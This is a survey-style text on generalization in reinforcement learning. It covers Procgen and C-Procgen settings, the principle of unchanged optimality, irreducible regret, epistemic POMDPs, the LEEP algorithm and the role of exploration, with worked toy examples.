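In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) rewrote Procgen's code so that researchers can read and change more than 100 settings, such as the player's speed, the size of a maze or the number of enemies. Each game step takes about 10% longer than in the original.

The settings show that some factors in Procgen always vary together. In Leaper, the player crosses lanes of traffic and then a river, jumping from log to log. The easy version always has equal numbers of road and river lanes, from zero to three of each, so only 4 of the 16 possible combinations occur. An agent that fails with three of each may be bad at avoiding cars, bad at using logs or unable to manage a long crossing, and no choice of seeds can distinguish between these explanations. In Ninja, levels with a wider range of gaps always have a higher probability of bombs.

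In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), Tan, Wang and Wang varied the two lane counts independently. Agents learned faster with all 16 combinations than with the original four, and faster still with the original four plus only six new ones. The researchers suggest that the added combinations served as stepping stones to the harder levels.

They also trained agents on nine games with some groups of settings left out, then tested them on those settings. The agents often did well, but in CoinRun, Heist and Ninja, leaving out certain groups stalled learning. Leaving out other groups sometimes raised the overall score, perhaps because the agent had been wasting time on levels that were too hard. The effect of a training set therefore depends on which levels it contains as well as how many, and a seed-only test controls only the number of levels.

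Researchers can also use C-Procgen to label levels after generating them. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who can't adjust the settings themselves can still label each level by its features and use those features to order the levels for training.

With adjustable settings, two laboratories can easily test different things under the same name. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that C-Procgen has no standard test and that different settings make results hard to compare.

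### From generated levels to human-made ones

Levels made from held-out seeds still come from the same generator as the training levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues tested whether agents trained on generated levels could also play levels designed by people.

They wrote level generators for four arcade games after studying each game's human-made levels. In Zelda, the player finds a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. In Solarfox, the player collects gems under fire in a ship that can't stop moving. In Boulderdash, the player digs for gems beneath falling boulders. In Frogs, the player crosses a road and a river, much as in Leaper.

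Every training episode used a new level. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. Others started with the easiest levels, and the difficulty rose by one hundredth of its range after each win and fell by the same amount after each loss. In the game Frogs, agents trained at the highest difficulty learned nothing in 40 million steps, while those trained with adaptive difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels.

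The table shows which training method did best on each game's hardest generated levels. Scores on human-made levels are averages over five levels, and percentages are shares of the maximum possible score.

| Game | Generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 32.4 of 51.8 (63%) | 28.4 of 46.0 (62%) |
| Zelda | 4.5 of 6.9 (66%) | 2.4 of 8.4 (29%) |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 of 29.8 (28%) | 7.0 of 50.0 (14%) |
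| Frogs | 0.57 of 1 (57%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

In Solarfox, agents did about as well on human-made levels as on generated ones, though this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, agents never won a human-made level. The researchers concluded that transfer depends heavily on the generator's design.

To compare the levels, the researchers generated 1,000 of the hardest levels for each game and plotted each level as a point on a two-dimensional map. All the human-made Solarfox levels fell within groups of generated ones. One human-made Frogs level was far from the rest because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were near a small group of generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why agents failed on those too. In Boulderdash, every human-made level was far from the generated ones, yet agents still scored well above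 random play. Distance on the map therefore predicted agents' performance poorly.

Training on a few human-made levels can prepare an agent for another human-made level better than training on an endless supply of generated ones. In Zelda, agents trained on four human-made levels scored 1.91 on the fifth. The best agents trained on generated levels scored 0.96 on that level after the same number of steps. Both scores are low, since the maximum is 8.

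A test on held-out seeds estimates how well an agent will do on more levels from the same generator with the same settings. It can't show how the agent will do on levels from a different source, however many seeds the researcher holds back. Testing that requires levels from the other source, which Justesen and colleagues had.

### Faults in the generator

Even when all the levels come from one generator, poor ones can distort the score. If a program places walls at random, for example, some mazes will have no route to the goal and others will be trivially easy.

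Impossible levels and trivially easy levels both shrink the generalization gap. Suppose an agent solves every ordinary training maze and 60% of ordinary test mazes, a gap of 40 points. If a fifth of all mazes are impossible, the scores fall to 80% and 48%. If a fifth are instead so easy that any agent solves them, the scores are 100% and 68%. The gap is 32 points in both cases, although the agent is no better at generalizing.

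Nearly all Procgen levels are probably solvable, so this effect should be small there. Adjustable factors can cause the same problem. Benjamins and colleagues warn that extreme physical values can make a task impossible, such as negative gravity, which would make a robot float away.

Difficulty also varies widely within a benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues explain that "easy" and "hard" in Procgen describe the range of levels as a whole, not each level, and Tan and colleagues show "easy" levels that are harder than some "hard" ones. A small training set can therefore be unrepresentative by chance. In the easy version of Leaper, each of the four lane counts is equally likely, so a set of ten levels has about a 6% chance of containing no level with three road and three river lanes. An agent trained on that set would have to extrapolate in the test without the researcher knowing.

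Near-duplicates make a test too easy, which is the opposite of what unrepresentative training sets do. Kruskal's algorithm can produce more than 557 million different mazes on a five-by-five grid, but only 192 on a three-by-three grid. An agent trained on 1,000 seeds of the smaller maze would have seen nearly all 192 layouts. New seeds would mostly produce mazes it had already seen, so a high test score could come from memorization.

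Moulin and colleagues faced this problem in MiniGrid's SimpleCrossing, which has few possible levels. They added small random changes to the agent's observations so that no test observation would exactly match one from training, but a test maze could still have the same layout as a training maze. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had already found that memorizing agents can tolerate small disturbances, so comparing the layouts and removing repeats would be stricter.

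### Why researchers still use seeds

Kirk and colleagues would still use generators. Varying the positions of walls, objects and enemies takes a great many levels, and they say generation is often the only good way to get them. The Zelda, Frogs, Solarfox and Boulderdash generators could each produce about $10^8$ levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. The maze grid above has only 16 settings, so an agent trained on one fixed maze per setting could memorize all 16 mazes.

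Tests built on hand-picked factors also cover only what the researcher thought to vary. An agent could pass separate tests of wall density and enemy numbers and still fail on an awkward arrangement of walls and enemies, which neither number measures. Cobbe and colleagues gave Procgen's generators as much freedom as possible so that an agent has to cope with many kinds of variation at once.

The criticism is strongest when researchers want to explain a failure or improve one particular skill. When they want to rank algorithms on overall performance, a fixed range of seeds lets every laboratory run the same test.

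Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. In the maze example, the researcher would set the wall density and the number of enemies, and seeds would supply thousands of different mazes for each pair of values. Obstacle Tower already works partly this way, with generated floor layouts and adjustable visual features. MiniHack, built on NetHack, gives researchers more control, because they can write out an entire level in its description language or specify only the parts that matter and let the generator fill in the rest.

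## Whether one policy can be best on every task

A researcher who can set friction or gravity directly can see which changes lower an agent's score, but not whether any agent could have scored higher. Suppose a robot observes only its joint angles and speeds, while the friction of the floor changes between episodes. A memoryless policy has to respond to the same observation in the same way on every floor. If slippery and rough floors require different movements, the policy will earn less reward on at least one of them than the best policy for that floor, however long it trains.

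### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed that benchmark designers avoid such cases. They want a single policy to be optimal on every training, validation and test task. If $R_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, there must be a policy $\pi^*$ for which

$$R_c(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} R_c(\pi) \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

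Being best on every task is a stronger condition than having the highest average return. Some policy always has the highest average, but it may be a compromise that is not the best on any single task.

Irpan (2019), in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*, recalled that the principle grew out of ideas that were "both clearly correct and not written down anywhere". Irpan advised making any change to the dynamics observable to the policy.

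Irpan and Song start from image classification, where researchers often flip or brighten training photographs. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Similarly, new textures in CoinRun don't change the best action. Neither do seeds that set only the starting position, as in the control tasks of Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, because a policy that is optimal from every starting position is optimal for every seed.

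Seeds are more of a problem if they also fix later chance events, such as the step at which the robot slips. A policy made for that seed could prepare for the slip, and no policy that acts without knowing the seed could match it. Irpan and Song acknowledge that the line between randomness within a task and differences between tasks can be subjective.

Their main example of a broken principle is gravity that the agent can't observe. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent sees the position and speed of each joint, but gravity affects how the speeds change, which a single reading can't show. A feed-forward network, which has no memory, therefore can't choose the best action for both low and high gravity.

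Irpan and Song care whether one policy can be best on every task partly because theorists often assume that training finds an optimal policy for the training tasks, then study how well it does on new ones. If each context has its own best policy, an agent with few training contexts can fit them closely, but as the number grows, training pulls the policy towards an average of conflicting behaviours, which may perform poorly. They think a test with such contexts becomes more like a memorization benchmark, and that good results on it depend on the contexts happening to be similar enough.

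The principle of unchanged optimality guarantees only that some policy is best on every task. Generalization can still be hard, because an agent may find a different policy that is best on the training tasks but bad on the others.

### Two levels that look the same

A small example shows how much reward an agent can lose when information is hidden from it. An agent chooses left or right ten times, and the picture on the screen never changes. In the "left" level, each move left earns a reward of 1 and each move right earns nothing. In the "right" level, the rewards are reversed. The two levels are equally likely.

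A memoryless policy goes left with some probability $p$ at every step, so its average return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(10(1-p)\big) = 5.$$

The result is 5 for every value of $p$. An agent that can see and remember its first reward averages 9.5, because it guesses on the first step, for an average of 0.5, and then knows which way to go for the other nine. An agent that knows the level from the start gets 10.

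The table separates what an agent loses because it lacks information from what it loses because it learned badly. The two scores of 8 are invented.

| Agent | Score | Best possible with the same information | Lost to missing information | Lost to poor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Memory, trained well | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Memory, trained badly | 8 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
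| Knows the level, trained badly | 8 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

More training can't help the memoryless agent, which falls 5 points short. Adding memory would recover 4.5 of those points, but the agent would have to see the level to recover the other 0.5.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that this split is always possible. Let $\Phi$ be the set of policies available to the agent, such as all memoryless ones. An agent's regret on a level is the best return that any policy in $\Phi$ could get there, minus the agent's own return. If $V(\pi)$ is the average return over all levels, the average regret is

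$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \Big[\max_{\pi' \in \Phi} V(\pi') - V(\pi)\Big] + \min_{\pi' \in \Phi} \text{Regret}(\pi').$$

The term in brackets is how far the agent falls short of the best single policy. The table lists this shortfall as poor learning. The last term is the irreducible regret, which even the best single policy can't avoid.

In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction. A policy is near-optimal *in expectation* if its average return is close to that of the best single policy, and near-optimal *in instance* if its return on each task is close to that of the best policy for that task. The memoryless agent above is optimal in expectation among memoryless policies, but 5 points short of optimal in instance. Ye and colleagues proved that when tasks call for opposite actions, every fixed policy can fall short in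 instance by at least half of the maximum reward, as this agent does.

A generalization gap can also appear in this example without any memorization. Suppose a memoryless agent trains on three levels, and two of them happen to be "left" levels. Its best policy is to always go left, which averages 6.7 in training and 5 on new levels. The agent has no way to recognize a level, so the gap of 1.7 comes entirely from the unbalanced sample.

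### Does supervised learning avoid the problem?

Irpan and Song think supervised learning satisfies the principle automatically. A picture can't have both "dog" and "cat" as its true label, so some function gives the right answer for every picture. That function minimizes both the error on each picture and the average error, so the only practical problem is finding it.

This holds when the input determines the label, which it doesn't always do. Suppose a dataset contains ten photographs, seven of dogs and three of cats, that are completely black because the flash failed. Any classifier has to give all ten the same answer, and the best answer, "dog", is wrong for three of them. No classifier is right on every picture, for the same reason that no memoryless policy is best on both of the identical levels.

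Another explanation for the difference, from Ye and colleagues, is that the two fields apply different standards. In supervised learning, the goal is only to find the classifier with the lowest average error, so nobody would fault a classifier for failing to recognize a cat in a black photograph. In reinforcement learning, researchers often expect an agent to match the best policy for the particular task it faces. On this account, the same conflict can occur in both fields.

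Some supervised-learning researchers also have to work to meet the condition. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) describes invariant risk minimization, a method that trains on data from several sources and searches for features that allow one classifier to be optimal for every source. A feature that correlates with the label in only some sources would not qualify.

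Even so, acting in a series of steps makes a difference, because an agent can learn from the result of its first action, while a classifier gives one answer and cannot correct it. Learning from the first action added 4.5 points in the two-level example. Repeated actions can also multiply a mistake. AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021) recasts image classification as a reinforcement-learning task, in which an agent that always repeats its single best guess gets a very low return when that guess is wrong. This risk arises because a limited set of training images leaves the agent uncertain.

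### Conflict states

Benjamins and colleagues worked out when a hidden context matters. For any two contexts, either one policy that ignores the context is optimal in both, or the best action in at least one state, called a *conflict state*, depends on the context.

Benjamins and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has three states. In the first context, one action leads to a state with a reward of 10. In the second, the dynamics are different, so the same action leads to a state with a reward of 1. In the third, the action leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there is 1. An agent that can't see the context can't tell whether to take the action, regardless of whether the dynamics or the reward has changed. Benjamins and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the policy receives the context as an input.

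Whether one policy can be best on every task depends on what the agent observes. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, which no longer shows the character's speed, two moments that call for different actions can look the same to a memoryless policy. Blurred images can have a similar effect.

Whether a benchmark satisfies the principle may also depend on the agent's network, because an agent that remembers earlier frames can tell the two moments in CoinRun apart. Irpan and Song point out that this makes approaches hard to compare, since each representation allows a different set of policies.

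### Noise that changes the best route

The principle can fail under noise even if the agent sees the whole level. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short path beside a cliff, for a return of 7, or by a longer, safe path, for a return of 3. In training, nothing goes wrong on the short path, so it is the best choice there.

During testing, the researcher adds noise. Each of the short path's three steps now carries a 0.2 chance of a fall, and a fall makes the return −10. The agent gets past the cliff with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so the short path averages

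$$0.512 \times 7 + 0.488 \times (-10) \approx -1.3.$$

The safe path still returns 3, so noise added only at test has changed the best policy.

An agent that learned the training task perfectly now has a generalization gap of 8.3 points, while one that never discovered the short path has a gap of zero and a better test score. The second agent's policy was worse in training, and nothing in training could have led an agent to prefer it.

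Weaker noise would not have this effect, because the short path is still better if the chance of a fall is below about 8.6% per step. A researcher who adds noise only at test time should therefore check whether it is strong enough to change the best policy.

Including the noise in training would not fully solve the problem if the agent can't tell which episodes have it. If half of all episodes have noise, the short path averages 2.85 and the safe path 3, so the best single policy is to always take the safe path. An agent that knew when to expect noise would average 5. Memory can't recover any of this 2-point difference, because the first sign of noise is the fall.

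In other tasks, training without noise can help. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) added controlled amounts of noise to the dynamics of games such as *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. Under some conditions, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained in it. Both groups could in principle have learned the best policy for the noisy game, so the likely reason is that a good policy was easier to learn without noise. In the cliff task, training without noise would lead the agent to learn the wrong path.

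### Ways to restore the principle

Irpan and Song's informal rule is to give the policy all the information it needs to predict the best action. Researchers can do this in several ways, or limit what varies so that the agent needs less information, and each choice changes what the test measures.

The most direct fix is to show the agent the context, for example by adding the friction value to its observation. If the context is fully visible, the family of tasks becomes one ordinary MDP, according to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025). The test then measures whether the agent can act correctly on a context value it has not seen before, and no longer whether it can detect a change by itself.

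The context also has to help the agent on new levels. A level's seed doesn't, because seeds are arbitrary labels and the agent can't infer anything about a new level from one. Showing the agent the seed would still technically satisfy the principle, since some policy maps every seed to the best moves for its level.

Showing agents the context improves results in some environments but not in others. Benjamins and colleagues trained a simulated walker in a fluid whose viscosity varied from 1 to 2.5 times the default. Agents that saw the viscosity learned faster and reached higher scores than agents that did not. In testing, agents that saw only the viscosity did better than those that also saw all the unchanging physical values. When the researchers varied the length of a pendulum, showing agents the length made no meaningful difference to average performance.

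In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents learned to infer the context while learning the task. These agents had the highest returns on a pendulum and on Ant, a simulated robot, but in CartPole a single policy without explicit context was also competitive. So a change in physics doesn't always make tasks conflict enough to hurt a single policy's performance.

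Context can be essential for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes two methods that provably find a good policy for new environments in this setting. The guarantee does not hold for methods that lack context information.

A second fix is to give the agent memory so that it can infer the hidden context. In some Atari games, the last four frames are enough. Irpan and Song also describe a recurrent robot controller that was trained under varied physics and learned to encode the physical properties in its internal state. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* relies on the same kind of inference. The test then measures both how quickly the agent identifies the context and how well it acts on it.

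Memory restores unchanged optimality only if the agent can identify the context before a wrong action reduces its return. On the two identical levels, the agent with memory averages 9.5 on each, while a policy that always goes left gets 10 on the "left" level. This loss hardly matters in a long episode. In a task with one irreversible choice, such as the cliff, memory may not help at all. Memory can also make learning harder, as it seems to have done for Packer and colleagues' RL² agents.

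If the reward varies, the designer can tell the agent the goal. Kirk and colleagues, citing the principle of unchanged optimality, say that the agent often needs some indication of the goal for one policy to solve every task. They also say that providing this indication takes extra design work, which makes benchmarks with varied rewards harder to build. They give the example of MDP Playground, a configurable set of test environments that can change the reward function but has no way to describe the change to the agent.

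Adding an arrow that points to the rewarded side in each of the two identical levels would raise the best possible score to 10. The test would then measure whether the agent follows the arrow rather than whether it can discover the goal from its rewards. The arrow helps only if training makes its meaning clear, and training levels can leave the intended goal ambiguous.

The last fix is to restrict the variation to things that don't affect the best action, such as background videos, colours or starting positions. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark does this. A good score shows that the agent can ignore irrelevant changes, but not that it can adapt when it needs to act differently.

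Researchers can also let the agent practise on each test task, though the test is then no longer zero-shot. Ye and colleagues studied how much earlier training can reduce the total reward an agent loses during this practice, compared with the best policy for that task. In some families of tasks, even knowing exactly how likely each task is can reduce this loss by at most a constant factor when practice is long enough. Earlier training can help much more over a limited number of episodes. Their method prepares a small set of policies that covers most tasks, then discards unsuitable policies during practice.

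### Later uses in training and theory

Sonar and colleagues turned the same condition into a training rule. In one of their tasks, a robot has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trains with red and green keys and is tested with other colours, such as grey. The key's colour doesn't affect the best moves, but a robot trained in the ordinary way does much worse when the colour is new.

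Their method searches for features of the observation that allow one policy to be optimal with both red and green keys, which should rule out colour. Each group of training levels has its own policy, and the robot acts on the average of these policies. Training adjusts the policies in turn, each to raise the average policy's return on its own group's levels. It aims for a point where changing any one group's policy would not raise that return further.

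This method generalized better than standard training in the key task and in a task where a robot opens doors with different physical properties. After training on doors with low hinge friction, PPO tended to pull with the outside of the robot's hook, while the new method found a more robust grip. So one strategy can work across a range of physical conditions, even when standard training doesn't find it. The method still depends on the principle, because the groups of training levels must differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged.

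*Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) gives a condition under which one policy can be best in every environment, for tasks with a single decision. The expected reward of each action in a given observed situation must be the same in every environment, though the average reward may differ. The best action in that situation is then the same everywhere, so researchers can combine the data from all training environments and use a standard learning method.

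A shared optimal policy may still be practically impossible to learn. Irpan and Song constructed an extreme case in which the agent knows its target but sees its own position only after it has been scrambled by something like a cryptographic hash function, which is very hard to reverse. One policy is optimal for every seed, but an agent would need an enormous number of samples to learn it. On a few training seeds, the agent could instead find a winning sequence of actions by random search and memorize it.

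Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, showed that in the worst case, every algorithm needs an impractical number of trials to find a policy that generalizes across a family of tasks. This is true even when the tasks have very similar rewards and dynamics, an agent can solve each one efficiently when learning it separately, and one policy gets a near-optimal return from the starting state of all of them.

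The difficulty arises because the shared policy has to be good only from the starting state. In states that policy doesn't reach, the best action may differ from task to task. Malik and colleagues proved that efficient learning is possible if one policy is near-optimal from *every* state and the tasks share the same deterministic dynamics. Checking that one policy is optimal on every task is therefore a reasonable test of a benchmark's design, but a poor guide to how hard the benchmark is.

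Researchers are still trying to separate these causes of failure. *Before We Adapt* (2026) varies the physics and the form of the observations independently to test which limits what an agent can reuse in a new task without further training.

### When the real task breaks the principle

The main objection to the principle is that real tasks often break it. Kirk and colleagues note that a simulator can give an agent the exact physical properties during training, but that these are usually unavailable to a robot in the real world. Similarly, a doctor can see a patient's medical history, but it only partly predicts the response to a treatment. A benchmark that always gives the agent the context does not test how well the agent acts without it.

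Irpan and Song partly concede this. They accept that the policy with the best average return may be good enough in practice for researchers who want a robust policy and don't need the best one for each task.

The objection seems right, as long as researchers compare an agent's score with that of the best single policy an agent with the same information could follow. Without that comparison, a memoryless agent that scores 5 out of 10 on the two identical levels looks like a poor learner, even though no memoryless agent could do better.

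Using each level's own best policy as the reference can even disrupt training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that automatically choose the training levels with the highest regret. It gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. It can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is always 1.

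The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, so their regret cannot exceed 0.9. A method that always picks the highest regret will keep choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and may never show it the ordinary ones. To solve this, Beukman and colleagues fix the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in the T-shaped mazes, then look for the highest regret among the remaining levels. This clearly outperformed the standard approach in settings with high irreducible regret.

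Researchers can't calculate the best achievable score exactly in most benchmarks, but they can estimate an upper limit. Benjamins and colleagues did so by training a separate specialist agent for each of 64 versions of CartPole with different pole lengths. They then compared the specialists with one general agent trained on all 64 versions without being shown the pole length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and completed about 40% fewer episodes. The difference was smaller on the pendulum task.

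These differences reflect both missing information and poor learning. Each specialist is in effect given the identity of its pole, so the specialists' average score may be higher than any single policy could reach. A specialist may also score below the best possible for its own pole, which would make the estimate too low.

A second reference agent would help to separate the effect of poor learning from that of missing information. It should have the same observations and memory as the agent under test, but train for longer and on many more levels. Its score is a lower limit on the best score achievable with those observations and memory. Suppose the specialists average 10, this reference agent 9.3 and the agent under test 8. If the specialists are close to optimal, at least 1.3 of the 2 missing points are due to poor learning and at most 0.7 to missing information.

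## Why a few training levels leave the agent uncertain

An agent can fail on new levels even when one policy would be best on all of them. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. Every zoo has a hand-drawn map showing where they live. The robot can follow the map, or it can look through each enclosure's window, which finds the otters 95% of the time.

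In the training zoos, following the map is best because the robot can learn to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows instead.

This example satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, because a robot that read every map correctly would do best in every zoo. The robot is uncertain because it hasn't seen enough maps to learn to read them, and training in more zoos would remove that uncertainty. More levels would not help if no single policy were best for all the tasks.

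### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues treat the robot's lack of knowledge as a kind of hidden information. They call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".

The definition starts with a prior $P(\mathcal{M})$, which gives the probability of each decision problem $\mathcal{M}$ that the agent might face. Updating this prior on the training data $D$ gives the posterior $P(\mathcal{M}|D)$. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one problem from the posterior and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees the current state but not which problem it is in.

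Each $\mathcal{M}$ covers a family of levels. For the zookeeper, one $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete way of matching maps to otter enclosures. The problems $\mathcal{M}$ that fit the training data all match each training map to the same enclosure, but they can match a new map to different enclosures.

A policy's score is its average return over these problems:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}|D)}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big],$$

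where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in problem $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior is accurate, this average equals the expected test return, so the policy with the highest average is the best one to use in the test. For a real game, nobody knows the correct prior.

The agent acts in an ordinary level that may be fully visible, and the epistemic POMDP describes only the agent's uncertainty, not the level itself. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses this point to distinguish the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which agents learn to adapt to tasks that actually vary. The epistemic POMDP assumes a single true problem that the agent has not fully identified.

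### Two doors and three tries

Suppose a new level has two doors, A and B, and only one leads out. A picture shows which one, but the agent has seen few pictures like it and is 70% sure it means A. The agent has three tries.

An agent that always chooses A gets out 70% of the time. If it instead chooses A at random with probability 0.7 on each try, its chance of getting out is

$$0.7\,(1-0.3^3) + 0.3\,(1-0.7^3) \approx 0.88.$$

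An agent that remembers which door failed always gets out, in two tries at most.

| Behaviour | Right on the first try | Out within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 70% | 70% |
| Choose A 70% of the time | 58% | 88% |
| Choose A, then B if A fails | 70% | 100% |

The random agent is wrong more often on its first try but can't get stuck at the wrong door. With only one try, as in image classification, always choosing A would be best.

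If a researcher tested the random agent by always taking its most probable action, it would act just like the agent that always chooses A. Reported scores can therefore depend on how an agent picks its actions, and Keshari examines this dependence.

Training doesn't teach the agent to try the other door after the first one fails. On the training levels, the agent can learn which door goes with each picture and open the right one on the first try. A policy that would switch doors after a failure then earns the same return as one that would keep trying the same door, because neither ever fails in training.

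*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example with four doors. It studies agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings and so are uncertain about any situation the recordings don't cover. In another example, the recordings of a city contain many trips on main roads and only a few on a shorter side street. A cautious agent always takes the main road, while an adaptive one tries the side street and turns back if traffic is heavy.

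They proved that the best policy in this setting is generally adaptive, and that the best memoryless policy can be far worse. The adaptive policy needs only the current state and a record of how much the episode so far has raised or lowered the probability of each possible problem. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also treats learning from recordings as an epistemic POMDP.

### Guessing what a picture shows

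Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues tested the argument on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of ten types of clothing. At each step, the agent guesses the type. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

Researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. Before training, they stored every possible guess for every training picture in the agent's memory of past experience, so it could not miss an answer by exploring too little.

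The agent learned to give the same answer to a picture every time, so on new pictures it was either right at once or wrong 20 times in a row. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues compared it with two variants that performed equally well in training. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the types from most to least likely. Both did better on new pictures.

The difference comes from what the agent does after a wrong first guess. If it keeps repeating that guess, its return is −20. If it guesses at random from then on, its return averages about −8.8, and if it tries the other types one by one, its return is at worst −9. Even an agent whose first guess was right for 90% of new pictures would average −2 if it repeated its mistakes, compared with about −0.9 if it guessed at random after a mistake.

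The best strategy here is to try the types in order. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, picking each type with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct. With the two doors, this rule would choose A about 60% of the time and raise the chance of getting out to 89%.

### How a policy can be best in training and bad in the test

If one policy is best in every problem that fits the training data, the agent can follow it and ignore its uncertainty about which problem it faces. A policy that is best in nearly all of them can still do badly on average. Suppose pressing a button earns 1 point in 99% of the possible problems and loses 199 points in the other 1%, while waiting earns nothing. Always pressing is the best policy in 99% of the problems, but it averages −1 point per step, which is worse than the −0.5 from choosing at random between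 pressing and waiting.

The safest action may not be the best one in any of the problems. Suppose an agent faces one of two equally likely problems, each with the same two buttons. The red button earns 1 point in the first problem and loses 2 in the second, and the blue button does the reverse. Either button averages −0.5 points, so a memoryless agent should wait and score 0, even though one of the buttons would earn a point in each problem.

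Although these cases may favor acting more randomly, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues proved that adding randomness everywhere can fail badly. PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages random actions, did improve test scores in CoinRun.

One example is a branching path with an exit at either the far left or the far right, where a wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. With ten forks, the best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to that side, which finds the exit on half of all attempts. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate per attempt falls to 19%. If it chooses at random at every fork, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A policy with no randomness takes the same path every time and may never get out. The agent should therefore act randomly only where it is uncertain, which in this example is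 the first fork.

### LEEP

An agent would need to know where it is uncertain, but computing the exact probability of every possible game is impractical. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP trains four policies with PPO, each on a different but overlapping random selection of the training levels. Where the training levels don't determine the best action, the four policies may learn to act differently.

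LEEP combines them by taking the highest probability $m(a)$ that any of the four gives each action $a$ in the current state, and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{m(a)}{\sum_b m(b)}.$$

If three policies always choose door A and the fourth always chooses door B, the combined policy chooses each door half the time. A simple average would choose B only a quarter of the time. Training penalizes each policy for moving far from the combined one. Without this penalty, the four could learn such different strategies that no single policy could imitate them all. LEEP randomizes when its policies disagree, but it doesn't keep track of which actions have already failed.

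When both were trained on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. LEEP's generalization gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than the untrained agent's, a decline that LEEP avoided. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze but did worse than LEEP.

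*Explore to Generalize* reports that after 50 million training steps, LEEP scored 6.8 on new Maze levels, compared with 5.8 for PPO. LEEP also scored higher than PPO in Heist (4.4 to 2.5) and Dodgeball (4.6 to 3.7). It did much worse in some games outside the original four, such as Miner, where it scored 0.8 and PPO scored 8.8. LEEP scored only 1.9 on the Miner training levels, so it had failed to learn the game.

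### Exploring more during training

LEEP is designed to limit the harm caused by the agent's uncertainty. Another approach is to reduce the uncertainty itself by exploring the training levels more thoroughly. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. In the test, it starts in the bottom left.

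They compared two ways of exploring. One was ε-greedy exploration. The other, called UCB, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried that action in that state. The second term favours actions that the agent has rarely tried.

Both agents learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agent still reliably took the best route, but the ε-greedy agent did much worse, even with the best of ten values for ε. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, so the difference can't come from how a neural network represents images. The ε-greedy agent had rarely visited squares away from the top row and had poor estimates for them.

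Besides exploration, it also helped to learn from whole episodes at once instead of one step at a time. Methods that do this beat the ε-greedy agent, but not UCB.

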